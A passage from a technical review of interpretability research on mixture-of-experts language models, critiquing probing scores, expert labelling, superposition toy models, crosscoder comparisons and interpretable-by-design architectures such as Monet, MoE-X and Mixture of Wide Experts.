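A classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.95 if 90% of the tokens are positive. An expert that receives almost nothing but LaTeX fractions could therefore score 0.95 on fractions even if its neurons didn't distinguish fractions from other tokens.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. It is reasonable to count the router's choice as part of what makes an expert neuron specific, since the neuron does nothing on other tokens, but the probe should then also count positive tokens sent to other experts as misses. For example, a neuron that detects every fraction its expert receives still misses half of all fractions if the router sends that half to other experts.

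Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the probing on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral with 20 concepts about how a user wants to be answered, such as formally or casually. The MoE models again did better than dense models with similar active parameters, including when the probe used only one neuron. This evidence is stronger because they measured balanced accuracy, for which always answering yes scores 0.5 whatever the mix of tokens, and because they had about 50,000 tokens per class. With that many tokens, the calculation above gives a best score by chance of only about 0.84 among Qwen3's experts.

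However, they still chose the best expert by its test score, and the tokens came from only about 100 prompts. If tokens from the same response were in both the training and test sets, a neuron could score well by tracking the response's topic.

A dense model would make a good control for both problems. A researcher could cluster the tokens at one dense layer into 128 groups, assign each token to its eight nearest groups, and report the best neuron in the best group. If the dense model's scores then rose to match the MoE model's, filtering the tokens and reporting only the best result would explain the gap.

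### A good probe score doesn't mean a clear neuron

Even a perfect probe shows only that a neuron separates the researcher's positive examples from the negative ones. The neuron may also respond to many things in neither set. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, the neurons of dense models had a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988, but the passages that activated those neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

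They also compared neurons with transcoder features on 113 ordinary probing tasks in eight dense models, and the neurons did at least as well in every model. Judged by probing, dense neurons hardly need a dictionary either, which suggests that probing is too easy a test.

The more demanding phrase test better supports the claim by Herbst and colleagues, because Gemma 4's routed neurons passed it far more often than dense neurons did.

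### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then moved from neurons to experts. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert they ran about 62,500 short passages through the model and ranked them by

$$\max_{x \in \text{passage}} \; g_j(x)\, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert_2$$

the most that the expert wrote to the residual stream at any one token. An explainer model saw 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A scorer then had to tell ten more of the top 40 from ten passages belonging to other experts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9.

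These scores are much higher than the 0.31 that Lasy and colleagues found for descriptions of the same kind on OLMoE. Part of the difference comes from the ratio of positive to negative passages. A scorer that is right about 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives gets an F1 score of 0.80 with ten of each, but only 0.55 with the 15 positives and 85 negatives that Lasy and colleagues used. The rest probably comes from the choice of passages. The top 40 are fewer than one in a thousand, and an average OLMoE expert runs somewhere in nearly every passage. So the labels may describe an expert's strongest outputs well but most of its outputs badly.

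The failed label for expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE, which scored 0.46, shows how this can happen. Of the explainer's 20 passages, 11 contained "i.e.", so the label was about completing abbreviations. The other passages included the "j" that begins "jungle", the drive letter in a file path and the "n" in a web address. The expert may well have a single job, continuing text after an isolated letter or two, but the explainer did not identify it.

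To check the labels against OLMoE's predictions, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 experts with 20 sentences each, and estimated how much every expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight.

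OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so an expert's place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected it. That is still informative, because an average expert has only a one in eight chance of being selected, and the labels came from different text. The control is less informative, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, and it leaves an average expert out 87.5% of the time anyway. Herbst and colleagues call the result causal, but they didn't remove any experts, and their estimate covers only an expert's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

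### Fine-grained tasks

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts are fine-grained task experts, not specialists in broad subjects or simple token detectors. For example, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a Qwen3 expert handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

They also used a measure that doesn't depend on labels. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the clusters each expert promotes with the average for its layer. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In late layers, the score was far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that the experts have narrow tasks.

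Some of that gap is automatic, because merging clusters can never increase this divergence. If each small cluster fitted entirely inside a large one, 5,000 clusters would always score at least as high as 10. The size of the gap is still informative, because an expert that promoted all biology words evenly would have no gap. But vocabulary clusters can't, in general, distinguish a task from a subject. For example, an expert that closes brackets only in Java promotes the same tokens as one that closes them everywhere.

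Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied six MoE models and reached the opposite view of single experts. They argue that each routing decision is too coarse to have one meaning, but that a sequence of decisions can have one. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in each of nine consecutive layers. One group contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

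With 32 experts per layer there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so it isn't surprising that tokens on the same path are alike. Ye and colleagues partly address this by applying the same clustering to the part of the stream that the router can't read. Those clusters were just as easy to interpret, but they were mostly repeats of one token, with an average of 1.1 different tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 4.3 for clusters from the part that the router reads. The paths therefore seem to group words by function. They are another way to study how an MoE model sorts tokens without training a dictionary, but they don't show what any expert computes.

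### What toy models show about superposition

The theoretical support for Herbst and colleagues comes mostly from the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues. In the main comparison, each network compresses 100 artificial features into 20 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. The dense network has all 20 dimensions in one space, while the MoE networks divide them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. A network is in superposition if it represents more than one feature per dimension. The dense network represented well over one, while the MoE networks moved closer to one as the number of experts grew.

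In these experiments, the MoE networks had less superposition largely because they represented fewer features. They had higher reconstruction error than the dense network at every setting, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

Herbst and colleagues cite this work as showing that superposition falls as routing gets sparser, but the main comparison doesn't test that. The networks ran 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, which is always 20% to 25%. Only the number of experts changed. (Some much smaller experiments, with two or three features, did vary the share and point in the same direction.)

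Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if its direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's, but the neurons can still be polysemantic. For example, two concepts stored along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts. A dictionary would still be useful for such an expert, even though it has no superposition. Even by this definition, 461 of 1,000 toy experts had no monosemantic feature when they trained 100 networks of ten experts each from an ordinary random start.

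### One dictionary for a dense and an MoE model

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared the two architectures with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of features. Each feature has a single activation $f_i$ but two decoder directions:

$$\hat a^{\text{dense}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{dense}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{MoE}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{MoE}}$$

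If one of the two directions is close to zero, the feature matters only for the other model. The score for this is

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

which is 0 for a feature of the MoE model alone, 1 for a feature of the dense model alone, and 0.5 if both directions have the same length.

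The dense and MoE models each had five layers and the same number of active parameters. Both were trained from scratch on about a billion tokens, divided equally among scientific papers, code and simple stories. The crosscoder read the output of the third layer of both models and explained about 87% of the variance.

| Features | Range of $\Delta_i$ | Number | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
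| MoE only | below 0.3 | 910 | more often than shared features |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | |
| Dense only | above 0.7 | 3,226 | less often than shared features |

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati conclude that the MoE model learned fewer but more specialised features. The feature counts support "fewer", but the activation frequencies seem to be evidence against "more specialised", because a feature that is active more often is usually broader. They didn't read any of the features to check, and say this remains to be done.

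The categories are also loose. A feature counts as "dense only" if its vector in the MoE model is less than 60% as long as its vector in the dense model, so it may still matter in both models.

The method for identifying shared features has a deeper problem. An ordinary crosscoder found many shared features whose directions in the two models were nearly at right angles, and the team took this as a sign that it was overstating the similarity. But we shouldn't expect two models trained from separate random starts to store a concept along the same direction. The team switched to a design that forces some features to have identical directions in both models, and the counts come from that version. They are weak evidence about MoE models in general, and they don't measure whether the neurons are readable.

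### Models designed to be read

Three groups have trained models whose own units are supposed to do the work of dictionary features.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer 262,144 tiny experts. To save memory, the layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and each pairing of an input half with an output half is an expert. The largest model averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks, against 0.520 for a dense model of similar size trained on the same amount of text. Park and colleagues contrast this small drop with the larger ones in Gemma 2 2B when SAE reconstructions replace the real activations, where the average falls from 0.571 to 0.473 for MLP outputs and to 0.337 for the residual stream. That comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because a researcher can read an SAE's features without putting its reconstructions into the model.

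The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic is mostly examples, and not all of them show an expert responding to a single concept. An expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds to the O in HClO, but also to the F in "Formula F2", a product name.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) introduce MoE-X in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. It keeps eight ordinary-sized experts but makes their neurons sparse. A ReLU sets most neurons to exactly zero, and routing favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. In models trained on chess games, they found the neuron that best predicted each property of the board and averaged the F1 scores. A dense model scored 0.356, an ordinary MoE model 0.424 and MoE-X 0.428, while the two versions of Monet scored 0.312 and 0.283. Nearly all of MoE-X's gain over the dense model therefore came from using an MoE model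 at all, though the MoE models again had more neurons to choose from (16,384 against 4,096). MoE-X led the ordinary MoE model more clearly at reconstructing the whole board from its neurons, scoring 0.840 against 0.734.

On ordinary text, a language model could describe the neurons of the small MoE-X about as well as the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The small MoE-X predicted web text slightly worse than an ordinary MoE model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.4 against 18.4. The medium version did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart.

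**Mixture of Wide Experts.** Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, changed where experts write. Each layer has 768 experts and runs 38 of them. Every expert reads the whole input but writes to just one of the 768 output coordinates, so no two experts in a layer can overwrite each other. A language model described each coordinate from 20 passages and rated how well the description fitted 20 new ones. With $r$ as that rating and $q$ as the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate, the score is

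$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

Unlike most scores of this kind, it gives no credit for descriptions so vague that they fit everything.

| Model | Prediction loss | Output coordinates | Coordinates after a random rotation | SAE on the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary MoE | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | not tested |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

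The new model's coordinates were about as clear as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model, and the features of an SAE trained on the new model itself were still slightly clearer. But the ordinary MoE model predicted text much better. Its loss was 0.197 lower, which means the new model's perplexity was about 22% higher, although the ordinary MoE model also had a third more parameters.

In the ordinary MoE model, Mankash and colleagues found that the coordinates of the layer's summed output were no clearer than arbitrary directions. They did not score the neurons inside the experts, so this doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues. It does mean that any clarity the neurons have is lost once the experts' outputs are added together.

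### What a dictionary adds to an existing MoE model

None of these designs helps with a model that is already trained. For such a model, the experts' neurons have two advantages over a dictionary. They need no extra training, and together they reproduce the layer's output exactly, whereas the SAE that Zhuo and colleagues trained on layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B misses about a quarter of the variance in that layer's output. Expert labels also take little work to produce, and they are a sensible way to get a first overview of a model, provided that nobody treats them as complete.

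A dictionary is most useful where a concept is represented by a combination of neurons. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a Monet-like model, gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" when active alone and "bird" when active together. Someone reading the passages that activate the first unit would find dogs and birds and call it polysemantic. A dictionary can learn a third direction for birds. Sparse routing doesn't rule out such codes, because it limits how many neurons are active, not how many meanings they share. The report describes the model's units as not yet monosemantic.

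A dictionary on the summed output can also combine contributions from several experts, and its description is far shorter. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 6,144 neurons per layer, while the SAE uses 100 features. Keeping only the strongest neurons would narrow the gap, but in dense models the remaining neurons needed a trained correction to work well.

However, a dictionary of a layer's output doesn't explain why the router chose those experts, and its features need the same checks as neurons. No one has shown that these features are clearer than expert neurons in the same MoE layer. That comparison would be easy to run on layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 98,304 expert neurons and a published SAE. The same explainer could describe a random sample of each, using passages from across the whole range of activation, and the specificity score from Mankash and colleagues would penalise vague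 descriptions. Until someone does this, the best approach is probably to start with the neurons and expert labels, and to train a dictionary for the layers where they are too mixed or too numerous to follow.
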